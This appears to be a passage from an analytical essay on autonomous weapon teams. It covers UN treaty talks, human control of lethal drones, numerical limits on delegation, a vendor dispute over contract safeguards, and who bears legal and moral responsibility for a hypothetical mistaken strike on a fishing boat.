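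About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Seven of them (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations before the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine is one of the few countries known to have used small drone teams in combat, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that it supported or at least accepted a protocol.

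The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia also raised procedural objections that led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). China's position is harder to classify. Hepworth and colleagues note that it publicly supported a ban in 2018, but on criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible.

Opponents of a treaty have generally argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Existing law does prohibit indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine aims the weapon, but it does not settle how long before an attack a person may make the necessary judgements, or how many engagements one judgement can cover. A treaty could settle both, for instance by capping how long a weapon may search for targets without a new decision by a person. States might not comply, however, because software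 limits are easy to change and hard for other countries to inspect.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention. The Red Cross points to 163 states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October, though supporting "an instrument" does not commit a state to a binding one. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready for talks outside the convention. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not bind several of the countries that build them.

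### Control or command?

*Meaningful human control* is the best-known standard for the role a person must keep, though states have never agreed on a definition. The UN experts now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene, but need not steer every aircraft.

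Hepworth and colleagues object that an enemy can take this kind of control away by jamming the radio. The control also slows the team down, and they find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy the standard. Jamming is the most serious of these problems, because if force is lawful or acceptable only while a link works, the enemy can decide when the team may fight.

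Having the aircraft hold fire until the link returns is reasonable in the channel, where the result is that some mines get laid and someone has to clear them, but not for missile defence. Some advocates of meaningful human control also count limits on place and duration as control, and those limits work without a radio. The definition that Hepworth and colleagues criticise is therefore narrower than the standard these advocates defend.

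Their April 2026 proposal, *meaningful human command*, places human authority in the intent the commander sets beforehand. The machine acts on its own within her bounds, much as a subordinate does under mission command. They take the phrase from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared such orders to the directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to speak. However, a doctor has to interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens.

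A serious weakness of the proposal is that a team may change its plan after the commander has authorised it to act. Suppose that at 01:30 she authorises the aircraft to sink a boat laying mines. In the plan she sees, aircraft four fires at 02:10, when the nearest other vessel will be 3 km away. Aircraft four's engine then fails, so the team re-auctions the task. Aircraft seven wins it and arrives at 02:25, just as a ferry with 80 people aboard passes 100 metres from the boat.

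The target and the weapon are the same, and the commander still wants the boat sunk. But she judged the proportionality of an attack at 02:10, and nobody has judged that of an attack at 02:25. A human captain who took over the task would see the ferry and make a new judgement. Mission command allows captains to depart from the plan because they can make such judgements. In the wounded soldier's case, the commander could approve the unanswered detour afterwards because it had done no harm, but approving the strike afterwards would serve no useful purpose.

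The commander's intent did include sparing the ferry, as Hepworth and colleagues could point out, but to follow that intent the software must recognise that a ferry 100 metres away changes the balance. That requirement is harder to write into an order than a boundary on a map.

A better rule would tie the authority to the facts that her judgement relied on. Those facts might be that sensors have detected the boat dropping mines, that no other vessel is within 500 metres, and that the convoy has not yet arrived. The team could freely change which aircraft goes and by what route. If one of the facts no longer held, the authority to fire would lapse and the team would have to ask her again. If it could not reach her, it would hold fire. Aircraft seven would then wait for the ferry to pass.

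This keeps most of the independence that Hepworth and colleagues want, while ensuring that a person's judgement still applies to the attack that actually takes place. It fails when the list omits an important fact. For example, the three conditions might all hold even if the boat has stopped laying mines and is now rescuing swimmers. The commander can reduce the number of such surprises by giving the team less room to encounter them.

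### How limits narrow a delegation

The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let $\lambda$ be the number of civilian boats that enter each square kilometre per hour, $A$ the area, $T$ the time in hours, and $q$ the probability that the software mistakes a civilian boat for a minelayer. The expected number of mistakes is

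$$E=\lambda\,A\,T\,q.$$

Suppose the team may attack minelayers anywhere along the 40 km of coast, up to 5 km out, for six hours. If 0.02 civilian boats appear per square kilometre per hour, the team will meet 24 of them. If the software misidentifies one in 50, the expected number of mistakes is 0.48.

| Limits | Civilian boats the team meets | Chance of mistaking each one | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
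| Whole coast, six hours | 24 | 1 in 50 | 0.48 |
| 8 km² of channel, two hours | 0.32 | 1 in 50 | 0.0064 |
| The same, and two sensors must see the boat drop objects | 0.32 | 1 in 200 | 0.0016 |

The limits on area and duration cut the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 75, and the limit on target type cuts it by another factor of four. The channel may be busier than the open coast. With ten times the traffic, the expected number of mistakes with all three limits rises to 0.016, so she should choose hours when the harbour is closed. Crab pots could also fool both sensors, in which case the second sensor adds little.

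A short duration also keeps her judgement current, because she can predict much more about the next two hours in the channel than about the next six on the whole coast.

A cap on the number of engagements barely changes the average damage when mistakes are rare, but it limits the damage if one fault affects every decision. Suppose a software update makes every fishing boat look like a minelayer. A team with enough missiles could attack all 24 boats, but under a cap of two it would have to stop after the second and report to the commander.

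The cap on engagements has to cover the whole team. If aircraft four and seven may each engage two boats, the total is four. If they share a cap of two and then lose contact, each could still engage two boats, which again makes four. It is safer to assign one engagement to each aircraft before launch. If aircraft four crashes, its permission is lost too, and the others must not reassign it. The team may then run out of permissions while a real minelayer is in view, but the total cannot exceed the approved cap.

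An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them, for example by laying mines just outside the 8 km². The commander can extend the area, but she should then reassess the attack, since the added water may include the ferry route.

### When the supplier sets limits

Companies that supply AI models have tried to set limits of their own. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive actions that were unprecedented against a prominent US technology company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's pitch in the drone swarm contest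 suggests that the company did not object to all military work on teams of machines.

The phrase "any lawful use" can cover fully autonomous weapons, because current law does not prohibit them as a class. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit them either, and officials can waive most of the review it requires. Anthropic's safeguard was therefore stricter than the law, and removing it would have left no equivalent restriction.

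The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, since it targets a company's ability to prevent use and repeated violations of policy, and allows waivers of up to a year. A contract clause that limits use does not by itself let a company disable a system, but a model that refuses certain orders might count as preventing use.

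The government has a good argument that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, and that a commander should not discover during an attack that her AI planner refuses to help. But the company may know better than its customer how often the model makes mistakes. If Anthropic believes its model is too unreliable to choose targets, the force should want to know that before buying it. Both concerns favour limits that the contract states openly and testers can check before launch, rather than unexpected refusals.

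A contract of this kind would need to define "fully autonomous weapon", which is difficult. Suppose Anthropic's model plans the watch in the channel, and aircraft seven picks out a boat and fires without human approval. Aircraft seven is then an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but the department could argue that a person made the important decisions, because the commander chose the channel, the hours and the type of target. Anthropic and the department could therefore sign the same clause and still disagree about whether aircraft seven may fire.

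## Who is accountable when the team causes harm?

Suppose the commander settles the matter by forbidding aircraft seven to fire. The aircraft now only look for minelayers in the channel. A lieutenant supervises them and approves the targets that a missile battery on the shore fires at.

At 02:05 aircraft two films a small boat whose crew are dropping dark objects over the side. Its software gives a 75 per cent probability that the boat is laying mines, and sends the other agents the label "minelayer". Aircraft five flies over a minute later, and its software, which has already received the label, also labels the boat a minelayer. The agent that keeps the list of boats copies the label too. Another agent then drafts a strike request that counts these as three independent sources. If minelayers and fishing boats were equally likely to begin with, one such source makes the odds 3 to 1 that the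 boat is a minelayer, and three independent ones would make them 27 to 1, or 96 per cent.

The lieutenant's screen reads "Minelayer, 96 per cent, three sources". He has 40 seconds to decide and approves the strike after 12. The battery sinks the boat and kills the three people aboard, who were setting crab pots.

### What each person knew

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
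| Commander | Some fishing boats ignored the harbour closure; her limits required two sensors to see the objects | She could have required the second sensor to judge without the first one's label |
| Lieutenant | The message on his screen; his last 30 requests had all been correct | He could have opened the video or let the request lapse |
| Developer | The software counts agreeing reports as independent, as page 212 of the manual explains | Each label could have carried its origin |
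| Tester | Agents spread a false label in 6 of 200 trials, none of which included a crab boat | The tests could have included the boats that work in the channel |
| Approving official | A summary that said the team passed 97 per cent of trials | The approval could have excluded fishing waters |
| State | All of the above, but in separate offices | It could have made one person responsible for putting the facts together |

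The battery's crew knew only that they had an approved target. No single person knew enough to prevent the strike, although the state's employees and its supplier together did. The lieutenant had the last chance to stop it, but also the least time. The developer had months, and could have designed the label to show its origin. The screen would then have kept the 75 per cent figure and shown that there was only one source, which might have led the lieutenant to open the video.

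### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that cases like this can leave nobody to blame. They call this a *responsibility gap*, an alleged situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
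2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to have that control.
3. So for some of the harm such machines do, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias did not think society could give up such machines, so he wanted law and moral practice to deal with the responsibility gap.

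Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion for war:

1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the weapon's limitations or if it makes choices they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot, because she does not control a weapon that chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer, so nothing we do to it counts as punishment.
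5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do. His main example, an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, is very different from a mistake about crab pots. He expected human approval to avoid the problem for some time. But he also described a case much like the lieutenant's, in which a pilot decides to fire based on wrong information from an AI system, and he doubted that we could still hold the pilot responsible.

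The premise about prediction is the weakest part of both arguments. Nobody could have predicted that the team would mislabel this particular boat at 02:05, but the developer knew about the double counting, and the tester had measured how often false labels spread. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a 97 per cent success rate does not rule out error. He is right that it doesn't, but people are responsible for risks as well as for certainties. We hold an officer who shells a village responsible for firing, even though she cannot predict where each round will land. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable, and the fishing boat case seems to be of the same kind.

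The gap would be wider if the agents had never copied labels in tests and had learned to do so during the watch. Even then, people would still have decided to let them learn in service and chosen how closely to monitor the changes.

### Can somebody still answer for it?

One reply is to hold a person responsible for the decision to field the team. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. The approving official could take this role. An official who had signed such a promise would probably have read more than the summary. He could also promise to explain the deaths publicly and to resign. But signing a form cannot make him guilty of a crime, and if he is punished for something he could not have prevented, Sparrow's objection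 that this is unfair still applies. The proposal therefore works best if the person who signs can also delay or refuse the fielding.

Another answer is to spread responsibility across the institution. This fits the table better, since five people each held part of the solution, but it also lets each of them blame the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to establish afterwards who was responsible. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, avoids this problem by giving responsibility, authority and accountability to the commander. That is clear, but the commander in this case had no power to rewrite the software. A force could instead name one person for each task before fielding, such as a tester responsible for whether the trials included the local boats. Investigators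 could then check whether each person did that task properly, which is much easier than dividing responsibility for one death among six parties.

Others deny that the gap is new, or that it exists. Hellström (2012), in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, assigns responsibility in imagined war scenarios with and without robots, and the same comparison is useful here. In a version with three human lookouts instead of agents, the first mistakes crab pots for mines, the other two repeat what they heard, and the lieutenant approves the strike. Probably none of them would be a war criminal, so much of the gap predates the machines. However, an officer could question the second lookout, learn that he never looked properly, and discipline him. With aircraft five, there is nobody to question or discipline, so the blame either disappears or moves to someone else.

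*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects Sparrow's argument as incoherent. One argument for this charge is that if the machine makes real decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it does not, the people who use it should be. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good answer in principle, because children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But it is doubtful that an image classifier decides anything in the way a child does.

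### Why a war-crimes charge would probably fail

To hold someone criminally responsible for a death, a prosecutor has to show that they caused it and that they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means accepting the possibility of a bad result and going ahead anyway. Ordinary carelessness is not enough at either court.

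The lieutenant believed he was attacking a minelayer and meant to kill its crew, so he did not intend to attack civilians. The developer and the tester did not intend to harm anyone. The official would be the hardest case if he had read the full report. A 3 per cent chance of spreading a false label might seem a reasonable risk to accept for one boat, but over 100 similar boats the chance of at least one such error is 95 per cent. It is unclear whether a court would consider the risk for each boat or for the whole deployment.

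If aircraft seven had fired by itself, prosecutors would also have to establish whose act the attack was. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which such an attack could count as the weapon's own act. Here the battery's crew fired the missile, so that problem does not arise, but they too believed they had a lawful target.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander can be guilty of crimes she did not order. Prosecutors must show that she had effective control over the subordinate who committed them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine was designed for human subordinates, though it looks like a natural solution for machines.

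Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so legally there is nothing for the commander to prevent or punish. The doctrine also requires effective control, which tribunals understand as the practical power to prevent crimes and punish offenders. The commander can ground aircraft two or have its software retrained, but neither is punishment. If an aircraft fires within a second of detecting a target, she may also be unable to prevent the attack.

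The requirement that she had reason to know is easier to adapt. The Yugoslav tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Suppose aircraft two had mislabelled a crab boat the week before. All twelve vehicles run the same software, so that mistake is evidence about every copy, whereas one soldier's mistake would reveal little about the other soldiers. A court that accepted this reasoning could find that a commander of machines had reason to know much sooner than a commander of people.

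The commander's one human subordinate in the case, the lieutenant, committed no crime, so the doctrine does not make her liable for his actions either.

Lawmakers could replace the requirement of a subordinate's crime with that of a machine's known tendency to cause unlawful harm. A commander would then be guilty if she had reason to know of the tendency and did not take reasonable measures against it. This would in effect punish negligence, and critics object that fatal mistakes are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal. It would also be odd to prosecute carelessness with a drone but not with a howitzer. These are good reasons to be cautious, but a law limited to gross negligence would be less sweeping, and a few states already allow prosecution of negligent war crimes.

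### Other ways to answer for the boat

A failed prosecution does not settle the matter, because several other kinds of liability have lower requirements.

| Form | Who faces it | What must be shown | Likely result for the fishing boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | Individuals | A prohibited act with intent and knowledge, or recklessness in some courts | Probably no conviction |
| Military discipline | Members of the force | Neglect of duty or disobedience | Possible for the lieutenant |
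| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by people acting for it | Depends on the precautions it took |
| Product liability | Developer or manufacturer | A defect or careless design that caused the harm | Possible, but with strong defences |
| Voluntary compensation | The state, if it chooses | Usually just that it caused the harm | A small payment without admission of fault |
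| War torts (proposed) | The state | That its military action harmed civilians | Payment owed |

**Military discipline** could apply to the lieutenant because he had 28 seconds left and did not open the video. According to the Red Cross commentary on the First Additional Protocol, failing to seek precise information warrants at least disciplinary sanctions. A force can reprimand him or remove him from his post without accusing him of a crime. But military discipline does not apply to a civilian developer, and senior officers who approved the system may be reluctant to investigate themselves.

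**State responsibility** largely avoids the question of what each person knew. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, which *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats as authoritative. A claimant does not have to identify one guilty person, and it does not matter whether the court regards the team as a weapon or as something like a soldier. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) considers conduct during development as well as use, which matters here because the state's best chance to save the crew came when it tested and approved the team.

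The claimant still has to prove a breach. International law does not prohibit every mistaken attack, and the state may owe the families nothing if it took all feasible precautions and the lieutenant's mistake was reasonable. The families could argue that separating the labels was feasible and that the state's test report showed why it was necessary. If they succeeded, the state would have to make full reparation, which can include money and an apology.

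They would also need a court with jurisdiction. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system can engage targets automatically, though people authorised this attack. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault.

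**Product liability** concerns the developer. Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, explains that civil claims do not require the state of mind needed for a criminal conviction. The families could argue that counting one observation three times is a defect. The developer would point to the warning on page 212 of the manual. In the United States, contractors often have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence encourages disclosure, but the lieutenant never saw the warning, so it did not help the crew.

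### War torts

A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, such as injuring someone through careless driving. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes an international system that would make states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. It would work alongside war-crimes trials. The families would not have to prove that the lieutenant was reckless, or even that his mistake was unreasonable. A narrower system that covered only serious violations of the law might exclude the fishing boat.

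Crootof also wants to give states a reason to reduce civilian harm, and the strength of that reason depends on how much they owe for each death. In the earlier calculation for the channel, requiring two sensors to see the objects cut the expected number of mistakes per watch from 0.0064 to 0.0016. Suppose each mistake kills three people and the state owes $1 million for each death. The requirement then saves the state about $14,400 per watch, enough to pay for a better second sensor. At $5,000 for each death, it saves only $72 per watch, which gives the state almost no financial reason to adopt the requirement.

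Paying compensation for deaths also has drawbacks. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, so criminal law would still have to deal with deliberate attacks. States would have to agree to pay their enemies' civilians, and somebody would have to decide disputed claims. Payment alone also wouldn't give families everything Sparrow thinks they are owed, including knowing who was responsible and why their relatives died. But for harm that nobody intended, the proposal seems more useful than extending criminal law to cover it.

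### The nearest person to blame

Without such a system, the public may blame the lieutenant. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator for a failure they had little control over. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

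Her best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that managers had told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and that filters in the water system had been causing trouble before the accident.

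Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them alone leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft were in a similar position.

The idea should not excuse every operator. A force could test the lieutenant's case by giving 20 other trained officers the same screen and the same 40 seconds, mixed in with other requests so they do not know which one matters. If 18 approve the strike, the screen and the training are mostly at fault. If 18 open the video and refuse, the lieutenant bears more of the blame. The test is fair only if the officers are as tired as he was and have also just seen 30 correct requests.

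### What the records should show

The force can run that test only if it knows exactly what was on his screen. To reconstruct the whole decision, investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The order, limits and approvals, with every change | Whether the team was allowed to look for boats in the channel that night |
| Each agent's software version, instructions and memory | What aircraft five had learned or received before it looked |
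| Original video and radar data | Whether the objects looked like mines |
| Every message, with its sender, time and the evidence behind it | Whether three reports came from one observation |
| The exact screen, and what the lieutenant opened | What he could have known in 40 seconds |
| The battery's orders, firing time and last chance to abort | Whether anyone could still have stopped the missile |
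| Test results, known faults and waivers | Who knew about the copied labels beforehand |

Maathuis and Cools would attach a confidence level and a rationale to each proposal an AI system makes. That is useful, but in this case the confidence level was wrong, so the message about the boat also has to show where each figure came from. If aircraft five's report cites aircraft two's, an investigator can see that the agents counted one observation more than once.

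Accurate clocks matter too. If aircraft five's clock is two minutes slow, its 02:06 report is stamped 02:04 and seems to come before the label it copied. Numbered messages that cite earlier ones would expose the error. Storage is a smaller problem. Recording at 5 megabits per second each, twelve vehicles produce about 160 gigabytes of video in six hours. They can easily store that much, but could not send it while keeping radio use low. If an aircraft crashes, its video may be lost, so both the sender and the receiver should keep a copy of each message.

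If investigators had a saved copy of aircraft five's software, they could also replay the decision. They could run the software on the same video 100 times with aircraft two's label and 100 times without it. If it answered "minelayer" 90 times with the label and 20 times without it, that would be strong evidence that the label changed its answer.

Such a replay cannot fully explain why aircraft two was wrong to begin with. Matthias points out that a neural network's connections don't directly show what it has learned, so people have to infer it from tests. If the agents are language models, their written reasoning may not explain the error either, as in the Hugging Face incident. And if the force did not save the agents' memory, the replay starts from a different state and may produce a different result.

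Logs have similar limits as evidence of what people were thinking. They can show that the video was available for 40 seconds and that the lieutenant did not open it, but not whether he trusted the number, misunderstood it or was too tired to care. A prosecutor who has to prove recklessness needs to know which of these was true. Logs also cannot show whether his mistake was reasonable, which is a judgement for a court or a disciplinary board.

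The state that fired the missile will usually hold the records, and may classify them. It could send a digital fingerprint of each log to an independent body right after the watch. That body could then detect any later changes to the log without seeing its contents. But the fingerprint would not show what the software never recorded, and the families would still need the state's permission, or a court order, to read the log.
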